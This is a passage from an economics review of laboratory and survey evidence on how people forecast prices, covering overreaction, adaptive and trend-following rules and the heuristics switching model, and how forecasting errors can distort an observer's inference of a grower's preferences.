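An earlier version of the paper, Afrouzi, Kwon and colleagues (2020), *Overreaction and Working Memory*, describes the procedure. In the main experiment, the researchers randomly assigned 207 online participants to one of six levels of persistence. Each participant saw 40 past values, then forecast the next two values in each of 40 rounds, seeing the new value after each round. To infer the persistence that participants acted as if they believed in, the researchers measured how much forecasts of the next value moved with the latest value.

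| True persistence | 0 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Persistence implied by forecasts | 0.45 | 0.62 | 0.77 | 0.85 | 0.91 | 0.99 |

People overreacted to the latest value, most strongly when the series was least persistent. If the latest value is 50 and the series has no persistence, the rational forecast is 0, but the typical forecast is about 22. When the series is a random walk, people forecast almost correctly. Overreaction was also stronger for forecasts further ahead.

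Fixed rules don't fit this pattern well. A naive forecaster would have an implied persistence of 1 in every column, and an adaptive forecaster's responses would also vary too little from series to series. Across the whole experiment, the best-fitting adaptive rule had $\phi=0.83$, which overstates how strongly people reacted when persistence was low. The best-fitting trend coefficient was about $-0.07$, so people showed no sign of the trend-following seen in the asset markets.

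More sophisticated theories fail in the opposite direction. Under *diagnostic expectations*, people start from the rational forecast and exaggerate the effect of the latest news. In a series without persistence, today's news doesn't help predict tomorrow's value, so people have no effect to exaggerate and the theory predicts no overreaction. The participants' forecasts fall between the predictions of this theory and those of the fixed rules, because participants adapted to the series they saw, but not enough.

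Afrouzi and colleagues get a much better fit by assuming that people know the persistence but have to estimate the long-run average. The latest value comes to mind for free and serves as a first guess, while recalling earlier values takes effort. A simplified version works for an observer. Suppose that the true average is $m$ and that a person's estimate of it gives weight $w$ to the latest value. The forecast is then

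$$x^e_{t+1}=m+k\,(x_t-m),\qquad k=\rho+(1-\rho)\,w$$

Setting $w=0.55$ throughout gives implied persistences of 0.55, 0.64, 0.73, 0.82, 0.91 and 1, all within 0.1 of the measured ones. This *mean-reverting rule* is also a first-order rule, with $b=k$ and $a=(1-k)m$. It resembles the rule followed by the four participants in the converging asset markets who used only the last price.

People who forecast this way may not have worked out how the series behaves. *Overreaction in Expectations under Signal Extraction* (Duffy, Hanaki and Yoo, 2025, revised July 2026) tested this by telling 124 students at Osaka University the exact formula for the series, including its persistence and the size of its shocks. Everyone had to pass a quiz on the formula before starting. In each round, students forecast the current value, which they hadn't yet seen, and the next one. Half of them also received a noisy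 private hint about the current value.

The students overreacted anyway. For those who had no hints and a series with zero persistence, the correct forecast of both the current and the next value was 75 in every round. Yet when these students raised their forecast of the current value by 1, they typically raised their forecast of the next value by 0.73. The implied persistence was too high for 29 of the 30 students. When the true persistence was 0.6, the typical figure was almost the same, at 0.71, and the implied persistence was too high for 20 of 29 students. Duffy and colleagues conclude that most people who overreact do so because they overestimate persistence. Among overreacting students who received hints, they attribute 80% of cases wholly or partly to overestimating persistence, and 13% only to overconfidence in the hints.

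The two teams therefore disagree about what people get wrong, which matters for decisions with distant consequences. If someone only overestimates persistence, the error should usually fade at longer horizons. A person who thinks that 62% of a deviation survives each round should expect only about 9% of it to survive five. Afrouzi and colleagues instead found that overreaction grew with the horizon, which fits a mistaken long-run average better. Duffy and colleagues asked for forecasts only one round beyond the current value, so their experiment can't show whether the error grows or fades at longer horizons. Both explanations lead to the same rule, with $k$ too high, for a grower who plants one season at a time, but an observer would have to choose between them if the grower were planting an orchard.

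### How quickly people adjust

All of these rules have fixed coefficients. In *Minimizing Errors or Surprises?*, Pei (2025) asked whether the speed of adjustment changes, using 41,490 forecasts by 801 participants in 18 market models from learning-to-forecast experiments. In every model, people on average moved their forecasts towards the last price, as an adaptive forecaster would. Pei then compared three accounts of how far they moved.

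In the first account, $\phi$ is constant. In the second, people keep changing it. They raise $\phi$ after two errors in the same direction, which show that they have been adjusting too little, and lower it after two errors in opposite directions. The third account works the same way, except that people only change $\phi$ after an error larger than they expected. Pei calls this minimising surprises.

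The third account did best in all 18 models, but part of its advantage over constant $\phi$ could arise without any learning. If a person with a constant $\phi$ accidentally overshoots, the next error will tend to have the opposite sign, and the next adjustment will tend to be smaller because it is back to normal. That looks like someone who noticed the mistake and lowered $\phi$. All three accounts are versions of the adaptive rule, so comparing them doesn't show how adaptive rules compare with trend-following or anchor-and-adjustment. A cautious observer could still conclude that $\phi$ is probably not exactly constant, especially after a large error.

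Pei ran the same test on the Survey of Professional Forecasters, which collects economic forecasts in the United States, and found no evidence that the professionals minimised surprises. For about a third of the variables, they seemed to keep tuning $\phi$ after errors of any size. For 10 of the 21 variables, their behaviour was in some respect the opposite of what the tolerance account predicts, which Pei suggests may reflect more sophisticated methods. A rule fitted to students may therefore describe professionals poorly.

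### Forecasts outside the laboratory

Surveys cover people with real experience of what they are forecasting, but they are harder to interpret than experiments because the researcher doesn't know what information each person had or what the best possible forecast was. A common test avoids this problem by comparing how people revise their forecasts with their later errors. People are overreacting to news if their forecasts tend to be too high after upward revisions, and underreacting if their forecasts tend to be still too low.

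Bordalo, Gennaioli and colleagues (2020) report in *Overreaction in Macroeconomic Expectations* that, by this test, individual professional forecasters mostly overreact, while the average of their forecasts mostly underreacts. This can happen when only some forecasters notice the news. Suppose the news should raise everyone's forecast by 10, but only half the forecasters notice it, and they raise theirs by 12. Each of them has overreacted, but the average has risen by only 6. In Duffy and colleagues' experiment, when students received different hints, individuals also overreacted while the group's typical forecast underreacted. An observer who wants to model one grower should therefore not take the rule from a published average of many people's forecasts.

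Overreaction isn't universal among individuals either. Afrouzi and colleagues found that stock analysts underreacted when forecasting the sales of most firms. But the analysts came closer to overreacting for firms whose sales were less persistent, and professional forecasts of the wider economy followed the same pattern. Experts therefore show the same link between persistence and overreaction as participants in the laboratory, though the overall level of overreaction differs.

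The same rule can look like two different biases at different times. Angeletos, Huo and Sastry (2020), in *Imperfect Macroeconomic Expectations*, found that after the main shocks to the economy, survey forecasts react too little at first and overshoot later. Cai (2025), in *Explaining the Macroeconomic Inertia Puzzle*, shows that the simplest explanation is that people project the current value too far into the future. Suppose a shock pushes income 2% below normal, then 4%, then 3%, then 1%. A naive forecaster, who always expects the current shortfall to continue, predicts 2% when the next shortfall is 4%, which looks like underreaction, and later predicts 3% when the next is 1%, which looks like overreaction.

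People may also use different rules for different horizons. Hommes describes surveys in which currency experts extrapolated trends when forecasting up to three months ahead, but expected exchange rates to return to a normal level over six months to a year. Excessive optimism about company profits seems to arise in long-term forecasts. *Belief Overreaction and Stock Market Puzzles* (Bordalo, Gennaioli and colleagues, 2024) found that good news makes investors too optimistic about long-term earnings growth, and that disappointing results and low stock returns follow.

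The closest evidence to the grower's case comes from a study of American beef producers that Hommes summarises. It estimated that 47% of producers behaved as if they expected the last price to continue, 35% as if they used a simple statistical model of past prices, and 18% as if they had rational expectations. But the study inferred those shares from market data rather than from producers' written forecasts. It had to assume how producers respond to expected prices, which is what an observer of the grower wants to find out.

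Some people may forecast well about their own lives. *Rationalizing Rational Expectations* (D'Haultfoeuille, Gaillac and Maurel, 2020) compared what American workers expected to earn with what they actually earned. Expectations were about right on average. Rational forecasts should also be no more spread out than the outcomes, because earnings depend on luck as well as on what people can foresee. The data violated this kind of condition for workers without a college degree, but showed no detectable violation for graduates.

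That doesn't show that the graduates had rational expectations, because a naive forecaster can pass the test. In the market where prices scatter around 100, a naive grower's forecasts have the same average and spread as the prices themselves, so the grower would pass. A trend-follower's forecasts would be more spread out than the prices, and the test could detect the difference.

### Students, small stakes and bare price charts

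Economists have good reasons to hesitate before applying rules from laboratory experiments to a farmer. Most of the participants were students, and Pei's results suggest that professionals forecast differently. But inexperience can't fully explain the forecasting errors. Afrouzi and colleagues found much the same errors among online workers and among MIT students of electrical engineering and computer science, and telling half of the MIT students what type of process they were forecasting made no detectable difference. Experience may help with some habits more than others. *Coordination on bubbles in large-group asset pricing experiments* (Bao, Hennequin and colleagues, 2019) cites evidence that young fund managers chased trends more than older ones during the technology bubble of the late 1990s.

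The low stakes are harder to dismiss. Fifty perfect forecasts in the Amsterdam experiment would have earned 25 euros, and a rational forecaster in the main experiment by Afrouzi and colleagues could expect a bonus of about $5. Afrouzi and colleagues cite research showing that people work hard even for modest payments, but working hard for twenty minutes isn't the same as spending a winter thinking about next year's crop. Surveys don't solve this problem, since most pay nothing for accuracy. The finding about workers without degrees helps somewhat, because people presumably care about their own earnings and have time to think about them.

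The experiments may also exaggerate how much people rely on past prices if participants see little else on their screens. But participants in the asset markets could have calculated the fundamental value, and the Osaka students had the whole formula. In the experiment in *Models of Investor Forecasting Behavior*, investors knew the fundamental value for certain, and a one-parameter adaptive rule still described their forecasts remarkably well. None of these participants, however, had a neighbour with news of a drought or a buyer offering a contract. A real grower who has such information may use it, so an observer should record it where possible.

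Time pressure also affects which rule people use. In *Time pressure reduces financial bubbles*, Anufriev, Neunhoeffer and Tuinstra (2024) found that participants in a hurry used simple adaptive rules, while those with more time extrapolated trends and produced larger bubbles. Haste alone therefore doesn't explain trend-following. When the experiment ran for many more periods than usual, prices tended to end up near the fundamental value even without time pressure, which suggests that some of the errors in a 50-period session come from inexperience.

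Researchers may have chosen the rules after seeing the data. With four coefficients per person and 40 forecasts to fit, some agreement between a rule and the forecasts is unsurprising. The best check is to choose a rule using one set of forecasts and test it on another. Afrouzi and colleagues fitted their model to forecasts one round ahead, and it closely matched forecasts two and five rounds ahead. Anufriev and Hommes found that a model in which people switch among a few simple rules predicted later prices better than rational expectations did.

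New experiments provide a further check on candidate rules. Bao and colleagues repeated an asset market with 21 to 32 people instead of six, to see whether a few odd participants had caused the earlier bubbles. Large bubbles appeared in six of the seven markets, and sooner than in the small ones, although individual errors should have cancelled out in a larger group if they were unrelated, as Muth supposed. Simple first-order rules again described many participants, and strong trend-following was behind the bubbles. Earlier classroom markets with 244 to 310 people had also produced bubbles, but participants there traded, so those results are weaker evidence of how they forecast.

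### A starting list for the observer

An observer can treat the ranges below as a prior and narrow them with the demonstrator's data. The ranges are most reliable in settings like the ones that produced them. The trend-following estimates, for instance, come from asset markets in which high forecasts push the price up, whereas growers who expect a high price plant more and push it down. For the grower, the naive, adaptive and mean-reverting rules are more natural starting points, though a trend term adds only one unknown. The observer should also keep rational expectations on the list, since some people may forecast well. The lower end of the range for $\phi$ is the least certain entry, because Anufriev and Hommes used 0.25 in simulations and did not estimate it from a participant.

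| Candidate rule | Forecast of the next price | Plausible range | Setting behind it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rational | True expected value | No free parameter | Not rejected for graduates forecasting their own earnings |
| Naive | $p_{t-1}$ | No free parameter | Some participants in steady asset markets; about half of beef producers |
| Adaptive | $p^e_{t-1}+\phi\,(p_{t-1}-p^e_{t-1})$ | $\phi$ from 0.25 to 1 | Steady asset markets; 0.83 fits best for series that forecasts can't affect |
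| Trend-following | $p_{t-1}+g\,(p_{t-1}-p_{t-2})$ | $g$ from 0.4 to 1.3 | Asset markets with swings or bubbles; $g$ near 0 for series that forecasts can't affect |
| Anchor-and-adjustment | $\tfrac12(m+p_{t-1})+(p_{t-1}-p_{t-2})$, with $m$ the fundamental value or the average past price | Weights close to those shown | Asset markets with lasting swings |
| Mean-reverting | $m+k\,(p_{t-1}-m)$, with $m$ the long-run average | $k$ from 0.45 (independent values) to 1 (no tendency to return) | Computer-generated series that forecasts can't affect |

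## Allowing the rule to change with experience and setting

An observer who fits one rule from the list to a grower assumes that the grower will keep using it. Suppose the price has gone from 50 to 60 to 70 and is about to reach 80. A naive grower with a $c$ of 2 forecasts 70 and produces 35. But the naive forecast has been 10 too low twice in a row, and the grower may notice this and start adding the last change to the last price, which gives a forecast of 80 and an output of 40. An observer who still assumes naive forecasts divides 70 by 40, gets a $c$ of 1.75, and concludes that the grower minds effort less, although only the forecasting has changed.

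Some participants in the Amsterdam asset markets changed rules in much this way. Anufriev and Hommes describe one who forecast the last price until period 24, while the price swung up and down, and then began to extrapolate, going back to the last price whenever a turn seemed due. Another started by forecasting the fundamental value of 60 but stopped after four periods, because the others' lower forecasts kept the price well below it. A third extrapolated strongly from the start and kept doing so until the last four periods, despite missing the turning points by wide margins. Anufriev and Hommes picked these cases out from graphs, so they don't show how many participants switched.

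### Two markets that differ by one sign

Which rule serves a person well depends on how the market reacts to forecasts. Heemeijer, Hommes and colleagues (2009), in *Price stability and volatility in markets with positive and negative expectations feedback*, compared two kinds of laboratory market. With *negative feedback*, higher forecasts lower the price, as when growers who expect a high price all plant more. With *positive feedback*, higher forecasts raise the price, as when investors who expect a share to rise all buy it. The price equations were

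$$p_t=60-\tfrac{20}{21}\big(\bar p^{\,e}_t-60\big)+\varepsilon_t\qquad\text{(negative)}$$

$$p_t=60+\tfrac{20}{21}\big(\bar p^{\,e}_t-60\big)+\varepsilon_t\qquad\text{(positive)}$$

where $\bar p^{\,e}_t$ is the average of six people's forecasts and $\varepsilon_t$ is a small random shock. The rational forecast is 60 in both markets, since a price of 60 follows if everyone expects it. But if everyone forecasts 70, the price is about 50.5 with negative feedback, and everyone misses by almost 20. With positive feedback it is about 69.5, and everyone is nearly right.

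Seventy-eight people in 13 markets made forecasts for 50 periods. They knew whether high forecasts would raise or lower the price, but they didn't know the equations. In the six markets with negative feedback, the price fluctuated for the first five periods or so and then went quickly to 60. None of the seven markets with positive feedback settled at 60. The price kept swinging slowly in four of them and settled at a different level in the other three.

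Participants also used different forecasting rules in the two kinds of market. Anufriev, Hommes and Philipse (2010), in *Evolutionary Selection of Expectations in Positive and Negative Feedback Markets*, report that a simple first-order rule described 40 of the 78 participants. With positive feedback, 15 of the 21 fitted rules had a statistically significant trend term, with $g$ between 0.28 and 0.97. With negative feedback, only three of the 19 did, and two of those terms were negative, meaning the participant expected the last change to partly reverse. Most participants in the negative-feedback markets used something like the mean-reverting rule. Colucci and Valori (2014), in *A model of expectations*, quote the original finding that these participants' predictions were typically a weighted average of the last price and the equilibrium price.

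Bao, Hommes and colleagues (2012) later tested how people cope when a market changes, using similar markets but moving the equilibrium price without warning (*Individual expectations, limited rationality and aggregate outcomes*). The equilibrium was 56 at first, dropped to 41 in period 22 and rose to 62 in period 44, according to *Adaptive Heuristics in Macroeconomics* (Hommes, 2025). In the eight markets with negative feedback, the price soon reached each new level. In the eight with positive feedback, it moved slowly towards the new level and then went far past it.

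Crop markets have negative feedback, so growers' forecasts should end up close to rational once prices settle. An observer who assumes correct expectations would therefore go wrong mainly in the seasons just after a change. But those may be the most informative seasons, because an observer can learn little about how a grower responds to prices when the price never moves.

### How the switching model works

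Anufriev and Hommes developed the *heuristics switching model* to explain how asset markets with identical rules could behave so differently. People in the model choose among four of the candidate forecasting rules: adaptive with $\phi=0.65$, weak trend-following with $g=0.4$, strong trend-following with $g=1.3$, and anchor-and-adjustment with the average past price as part of the anchor. The simulations start with a quarter of the people using each rule.

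In every period, the model scores each rule $h$ by how well it would have forecast the latest price:

$$U_{h,t-1}=-\big(p_{t-1}-p^e_{h,t-1}\big)^2+\eta\,U_{h,t-2}$$

A rule's score is minus its latest squared error, plus a fraction $\eta$ of its previous score, so $\eta$ measures memory. At $\eta=0$ only the latest error counts, and at $\eta=0.7$ an error from five periods ago still has about 17% of its original weight.

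The scores then change the share $n_{h,t}$ of people who use each rule:

$$n_{h,t}=\delta\,n_{h,t-1}+(1-\delta)\,\frac{\exp(\lambda U_{h,t-1})}{\sum_j\exp(\lambda U_{j,t-1})}$$

A fraction $\delta$ of people keep their rule whatever its score, which gives the model inertia. The rest choose again according to the fraction on the right, which is the noisily rational choice formula applied to rules instead of actions. The *intensity of choice* $\lambda$ replaces $\beta$ and sets how reliably people pick the rule with the better score. The model then averages the four forecasts, weighted by the share of people using each rule, and puts the result into the market's price equation. It uses the new price to compute the next round of scores.

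Suppose that only two rules are in use, with half the population each and no earlier record, and that they have just missed the price by 2 and by 5. Their scores are $-4$ and $-25$. With $\lambda=0.4$, people who choose again pick the better rule more than 99.9% of the time. But with $\delta=0.9$ only a tenth of people choose again, so the better rule's share becomes

$$0.9\times 0.5+0.1\times 0.9998\approx 0.55$$

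People in the model quickly see which rule is better but take longer to switch to it. If the same rule stays ahead by the same margin, its share passes 75% after seven periods and 90% only after 16.

The shares describe a population, but the observer usually has only one grower. The observer can read each share as the probability that the grower is using that rule. With $\delta=0.9$, a grower reconsiders once in ten seasons on average, and about a third of growers would go ten seasons without reconsidering. Anufriev and colleagues mention another reading for their version of the model, in which everyone blends the rules' forecasts and gradually changes the weights. The two readings would lead to different ledger entries. If one rule forecasts 50 and the other 70, and $c=2$, a grower who switches between rules produces either 25 or 35, while one who blends them produces something in between.

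In the model, people's forecasts also affect the prices used to score their rules. If many people in an asset market extrapolate, they produce trends that make extrapolation score well, whereas the price settles if many use the adaptive rule, and that rule then does best. A small difference in opening prices can therefore determine which rule people end up using, and an observer who knows the market's structure but not its history may guess the wrong one.

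### How well it fits

Anufriev and Hommes tested the model on 20 asset markets. Fourteen of these had been used to estimate individual rules. The other six were from 2008, and in them people could forecast prices as high as 1,000 and large bubbles formed. Each model predicted the price in each period from the actual prices in earlier periods. The table shows the mean squared error in five of the markets. The standard settings are $\lambda=0.4$, $\eta=0.7$ and $\delta=0.9$.

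| Model | Steady price | Lasting swings | Shrinking swings | No computer traders | Forecasts up to 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rational | 10.82 | 9.32 | 300.99 | 571.59 | 138,314 |
| Naive | 0.05 | 2.45 | 141.06 | 257.72 | 15,896 |
| Adaptive | 0.04 | 4.61 | 210.33 | 358.26 | 28,323 |
| Weak trend-following | 0.14 | 1.13 | 92.22 | 203.06 | 8,996 |
| Strong trend-following | 0.66 | 0.81 | 90.59 | 182.35 | 2,909 |
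| Anchor-and-adjustment | 0.48 | 0.66 | 66.26 | 159.24 | 16,066 |
| Four rules, fixed equal shares | 0.17 | 0.66 | 67.66 | 141.08 | 7,460 |
| Switching, standard settings | 0.11 | 0.29 | 41.34 | 85.51 | 2,931 |
| Switching, fitted settings | 0.03 | 0.16 | 35.35 | 76.44 | 2,815 |

Rational expectations predict worst in every market. The best single rule varies from market to market, so someone would have to know in advance which to pick. The switching model with standard settings comes close to the best single rule or beats it. When Anufriev and Hommes fitted the settings to each market, the model had the lowest error in 19 of the 20. The exception was one of the 2008 bubble markets, where strong trend-following alone predicted better.

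The fitted version has three adjustable numbers and the single rules have none, so some of its better fit comes from that flexibility alone. Anufriev and Hommes checked this by fitting the model to 40 periods at a time and predicting the next one or two. They compared its predictions with those of a standard statistical formula that forecasts each price from the previous two. The formula predicted better in one or both of these tests in only four of the 20 markets.

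Fitting the settings didn't always make predictions more accurate. In one market with growing swings, the average squared error two periods ahead was 26.9 with fitted settings, 9.5 with the standard settings and 203 with the statistical formula. Across seven markets that Anufriev and Hommes report in detail, the fitted $\lambda$ ranged from 0.13 to 10, the highest value they allowed, and $\delta$ from 0.11 to 0.93, often with little gain in accuracy. If 50 periods of market prices aren't enough to estimate these settings, a grower's ledger with one entry a year won't be either.

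The case for switching is weaker in markets like the grower's. Anufriev and colleagues fitted a version with only two rules, adaptive ($\phi=0.75$) and trend-following ($g=1$), to 12 of the markets from the experiment by Heemeijer and colleagues. They left out one in which somebody had forecast 5,250, probably by mistyping. These are the mean squared errors before any fitting:

| Model | Negative feedback | Positive feedback |
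|---|---|---|
| Rational | 2.57 | 46.83 |
| Adaptive | 2.30 | 3.00 |
| Trend-following | 21.11 | 0.93 |
| Both rules, fixed equal shares | 7.98 | 1.05 |
| Switching | 3.30 | 0.91 |

With negative feedback, the adaptive rule alone predicts better than the switching model, and so does even the assumption of rational expectations. When Anufriev and colleagues fitted the three switching settings, the switching model's error fell to 2.30, the same as for the adaptive rule alone. The switching model is useful here mainly because it covers both kinds of market, which matters little to an observer who already knows which kind the grower sells in.

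### Watching people choose

The asset-market results are indirect evidence of switching, because Anufriev and Hommes fitted the shares of people using each rule to prices and did not ask anyone which rule they were using. Two experiments have looked for *microfoundations*, the economists' term for evidence about the individual behaviour underlying such a model.

In the simpler one, *Microfoundations for switching behavior in heterogeneous agent models* (2016), people repeatedly chose among two, three or four investment funds, whose returns the researchers had generated beforehand. A switching formula of the same general kind described most of their choices well.

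In the other, people's choices affected what each option paid. Anufriev, Chernulich and Tuinstra (2018), in *A laboratory experiment on the heuristic switching model*, had 80 people in groups of ten choose between two investments for 40 rounds, then for 40 more in new groups. One investment stood for a cheap forecasting rule that destabilises the market, and the other for an expensive rule that calms it. When the market was at rest, the cheap option paid more, by 8 units in one setting and by 0.1 in the other. As people moved to it, the market drifted away from rest and the expensive option became the better choice.

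With the large gap, every group went through two or three bubbles and crashes in the first half of its 40 rounds, as switching models predict. The pattern then disappeared. People had become cautious, and the estimated intensity of choice was 0.12, compared with 5.71 when the gap was small. In the model, intensity of choice is a fixed trait, but the estimates differed by a factor of about 50 between two tasks the same people did on the same day.

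The two estimates imply more similar choices than their sizes suggest. The choice formula predicts that about 67% of people would choose the cheap option when it was ahead by 8 units in the first setting, and about 61% when it was ahead by 0.1 in the second. People seem to judge a difference relative to the differences they are used to. An observer who wants to apply $\lambda$ from one market to another could therefore try dividing each rule's errors by the typical error in that market before scoring them. Whether this would work for forecasting is a guess, because the participants in both experiments chose between labelled investments and never saw a forecasting rule.

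### Errors too regular to miss

Mills objected in 1961 that sensible people wouldn't keep making a forecasting error they could easily see. Hommes calls a later form of this objection the *Lucas critique*, after the economist Robert Lucas. The critique is that simple rules lead to systematic errors, and that people will learn from these errors and change how they forecast. Economists also use the name for a warning that follows from this, that a relationship estimated under one policy may not hold under another. Lucas wrote in 1986 that it should be possible to test by experiment whether people learn their way to a stable outcome.

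Cobweb markets are a good place to test whether people change their forecasting rule with experience, because naive expectations can fail visibly there. If supply responds strongly enough to the expected price, naive forecasts keep the price alternating between high and low indefinitely, and growers who use them make the same mistake every time. Forecasting the average of all past prices would instead help bring the price to its equilibrium.

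Hommes describes stable and unstable laboratory cobweb markets from 2007. In the stable markets, participants found the equilibrium price and stayed near it. In the unstable markets, the endless alternation that naive forecasting would have produced didn't appear. The average price was close to the rational one, and one period's price didn't help predict the next. Participants had got rid of the regular error, but the price still fluctuated much more than it would have under rational expectations, so they hadn't learned to forecast the equilibrium.

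Hommes and Thomas Lux later reproduced these results with simulated forecasters who used the mean-reverting rule and kept adjusting its two numbers, $m$ and $k$. In both types of market, $k$ ended up near zero, so the simulated forecasters mostly ignored the last price. But in the unstable type, they kept revising their estimates of the average $m$, which kept the price moving.

This casts doubt on the most worrying example of a wrongly inferred preference, the adaptive grower who seemed to produce less whenever the crop was worth more. The price alternated between 40 and 60, and the grower's forecast was wrong by 14.8 every season. Forecasting 50 every time would have cut the error to 10, and noticing the alternation would have removed it. If growers behave like the laboratory participants, few would keep such a rule for long.

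Less obvious errors can last. In the experiment by Afrouzi and colleagues, people who saw a series of independent values still moved their forecasts 45% of the way from the average toward the latest value. The typical error of such a forecast is only about 10% larger than the smallest possible, compared with 41% for a naive forecast. Because every outcome contains so much unavoidable noise, a person could go through 40 rounds without noticing the mistake. The Lucas critique is therefore a much weaker reason to doubt rules whose errors are hard to detect amid the noise than to doubt rules that make large, regular errors.

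### Searching for a better rule

The switching model gives people a fixed menu of rules, while real people may adjust a rule little by little. Hommes describes a model of this kind that he published with Anufriev and Tomasz Makarewicz in 2019. Each simulated forecaster in it uses the rule

$$p^e_t=\phi\,p_{t-1}+(1-\phi)\,p^e_{t-1}+g\,(p_{t-1}-p_{t-2})$$

which adds a trend term to the adaptive rule. A forecaster carries around 20 versions of this rule with different values of $\phi$ and $g$, and improves them with a *genetic algorithm*, a search method loosely modelled on natural selection. After each new price, the versions that would have forecast it well are more likely to be copied, a few copies change at random, and a changed copy survives only if it would have done better than the one it replaces.

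When the simulated forecasters traded places with the participants of the experiment by Bao and colleagues, the prices they produced over 65 periods were close to the real ones. The coefficients they settled on depended on the feedback:

| Feedback | Weight on the last price, $\phi$ | Trend coefficient, $g$ |
|---|---|---|
| Negative | about 0.5 | about 0 |
| Positive | about 0.95 | about 0.9 |

These are typical values for computer programs, which varied widely. But they agree fairly well with the rules that Heemeijer and colleagues estimated from people's forecasts, where trend terms were common only with positive feedback. For the grower, they suggest an adaptive rule with a moderate $\phi$ and little or no trend term. The full search would be hard to fit to one person's choices, because it is so random that an observer would need many simulations to estimate how probable a given forecast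 was.

### Mistakes or sensible habits

Whether a surviving rule is a mistake depends on how the price behaves. If the price is a random walk, the naive forecast is the best possible. More generally, when a share $\rho$ of each deviation from the average carries over to the next season, the naive forecast's mean squared error is $2/(1+\rho)$ times the smallest possible. That is twice the minimum at $\rho=0$, but only 5% above it at $\rho=0.9$. Many prices and economic indicators are so persistent that a more complicated method would improve the forecast very little.

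With positive feedback, a participant can even earn less by making the theoretically correct forecast. Suppose five of the six people in one of these markets forecast 70, while the sixth works out the equilibrium and forecasts 60. The price is then 67.9. Heemeijer and colleagues paid nothing for errors of 7 or more, so the sixth person earns nothing, while the others each earn about 46 of a possible 50 cents. An adviser who persuaded only one participant to forecast 60 would have cost that person money, although all six would have been right if they had all forecast 60.

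People also don't seem to extrapolate from past success automatically. In *Microfoundations for switching behavior in heterogeneous agent models*, participants followed past returns more closely when those returns better predicted future ones.

There is still good evidence that people make real mistakes. The participant who kept extrapolating despite repeatedly missing turning points was losing money, and the Osaka students overreacted even though they knew the formula for the series. Such errors do not always cancel out across people. Hommes points out that Muth allowed for an exception to rational expectations when individual errors are strongly correlated and depend systematically on something else. In markets with positive feedback, people extrapolate the same trend at the same time, so their errors meet both conditions.

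People probably adapt their rules to the setting, but only as far as feedback shows they need to. An error too small for the grower to notice, or to have much reason to correct, can still distort the preference an observer infers. In the market where prices scatter around 100, a grower with a $c$ of 2 who reacts to a price of 120 by forecasting 109 produces 54.5 units when 50 would have been best, and loses less than 1% of the value of the season. An observer who assumes a forecast of 100 infers a $c$ of 1.83, which is about 8% too low. In general, a small fractional error in the forecast leads to about the same fractional error in $c$, but the fraction of value the grower loses is only the square of that error.

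## Checking whether people act on their own forecasts

Every estimate of $c$ so far depends on the assumption that the grower produces the best quantity for the price they expect. Learning-to-forecast experiments can't test this assumption, because a computer makes the choices. If people only partly act on what they expect, an observer who knew all their forecasts would still get their preferences wrong.

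### Forecasting and producing in the same market

Bao, Duffy and Hommes (2013), in *Learning, forecasting and optimizing*, had participants choose output themselves in a crop market with negative feedback. Each of six firms earned the price times its output $q$, minus $3q^2$. This is the grower's formula with $c=6$, so the best output is a sixth of the forecast price. Because the researchers set $c$, they knew what value an observer should infer. If every firm forecast correctly and chose its best output, the price would be about 30.7 and each firm would produce 5.12.

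The 198 participants, mostly students in Amsterdam, each took part in one of five versions lasting 50 periods. The last column shows when the price came within 5 of its equilibrium and stayed there.

| Participants' task | People | Markets | Price settled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecast, paid for accuracy | 24 | 4 | By period 4 in every market |
| Forecast, paid the firm's profit | 18 | 3 | Between periods 4 and 33 |
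| Choose output | 42 | 7 | Between periods 4 and 33 |
| Forecast, then choose output | 42 | 7 | In only two markets |
| Work in pairs, one forecasting and one choosing output | 72 | 6 | Between periods 6 and 36 |

Many people who did both tasks did not act on their own forecasts. Bao and colleagues counted participants as acting on their forecasts if their average output was within 0.5 of a sixth of their average forecast. Only 17 of 42 individuals passed, compared with 25 of 36 pairs. The test is lenient, since producing too much in one period can offset producing too little in another. Measured period by period, individuals' output was on average 1.74 units from the best choice, compared with 0.58 for pairs.

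Errors of this size can mislead an observer about $c$, even one who knows the exact forecast. If someone whose true $c$ is 6 forecasts 30.7 and chooses an output 1.74 above or below the best one, the observer will infer a $c$ of 4.5 or 9.1, respectively. With an error of 0.58, the estimates are 5.4 and 6.8.

The participants had little reason to be careful. Missing the best output by 1.74 lowered their score by about 9 points out of nearly 1,300, which was worth less than a fifth of a euro cent because output counted for only half of their pay. But the pairs faced the same incentives and did much better. The researchers suspect that doing both tasks was too demanding. They also warn that asking for a forecast may have disturbed the choice that followed, because prices settled more readily when people chose output without forecasting.

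For people who only chose output, the researchers multiplied each output by six to find the forecast that would have justified it. Those implied forecasts would have earned 59% of what perfect play earns, while people who made forecasts earned 87%. An observer who knew $c$ and assumed that the producers chose the best output given their forecasts would conclude that they were poor forecasters, when some of them may have been poor at choosing output.

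### Trading on a forecast

In Bao, Hommes and Makarewicz (2017), *Bubble formation and (in)efficient markets in learning-to-forecast and optimise experiments*, 144 people took part in asset markets with positive feedback. They either forecast, traded, or did both, with eight markets of six people for each task. The asset's fundamental value was 66. The price differed from this value by an average of 9.5% when people only forecast, 24.7% when they only traded, and 36% when they did both. In one market where people did both, the price reached 225.

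The best quantity to trade was a sixth of the *excess return* a participant expected, meaning the gain from holding the asset instead of a bond. If the price was 60 and a participant forecast 66, the expected excess return was 6.3, and the best trade was to buy 1.05 units. Participants had a calculator for the return and a table of payoffs. The researchers tossed a coin at the end to decide which task to pay for, so that participants couldn't use one task to insure against mistakes in the other.

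Only 11 of the 48 people who did both tasks traded in line with their own forecasts. Two of the others stopped trading after the tenth period but kept changing their forecasts. Some people sold the asset while forecasting that it would do better than the bond, which risk aversion can't explain. Across participants, trades changed by about 0.06 units for each unit of past and expected returns combined, while the best response was 0.167. An observer who assumed people acted fully on their forecasts would infer that they minded risk almost three times as much as the payoff formula implied.

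The participants' forecasting rules changed too. Those who only forecast gave roughly equal weight to the last price and their own last forecast, then added about 40% of the last price change. The group that also traded extrapolated price changes just as strongly, but gave almost all the weight to the last price. Rules estimated from people who only forecast may therefore make traders look more cautious than they are. In the crop market, by contrast, the adaptive rule was the most common whether or not people also chose output.

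### What investors expect and what they own

Because the laboratory stakes were small, people who invest their own savings provide a useful check. For *Five Facts about Beliefs and Portfolios* (2019, revised 2020), Giglio, Maggiori and colleagues surveyed clients of the asset manager Vanguard every two months and matched their answers to their accounts. They collected 46,419 responses between February 2017 and June 2020. The average respondent had about $520,000 at Vanguard, with 67.5% of it in shares.

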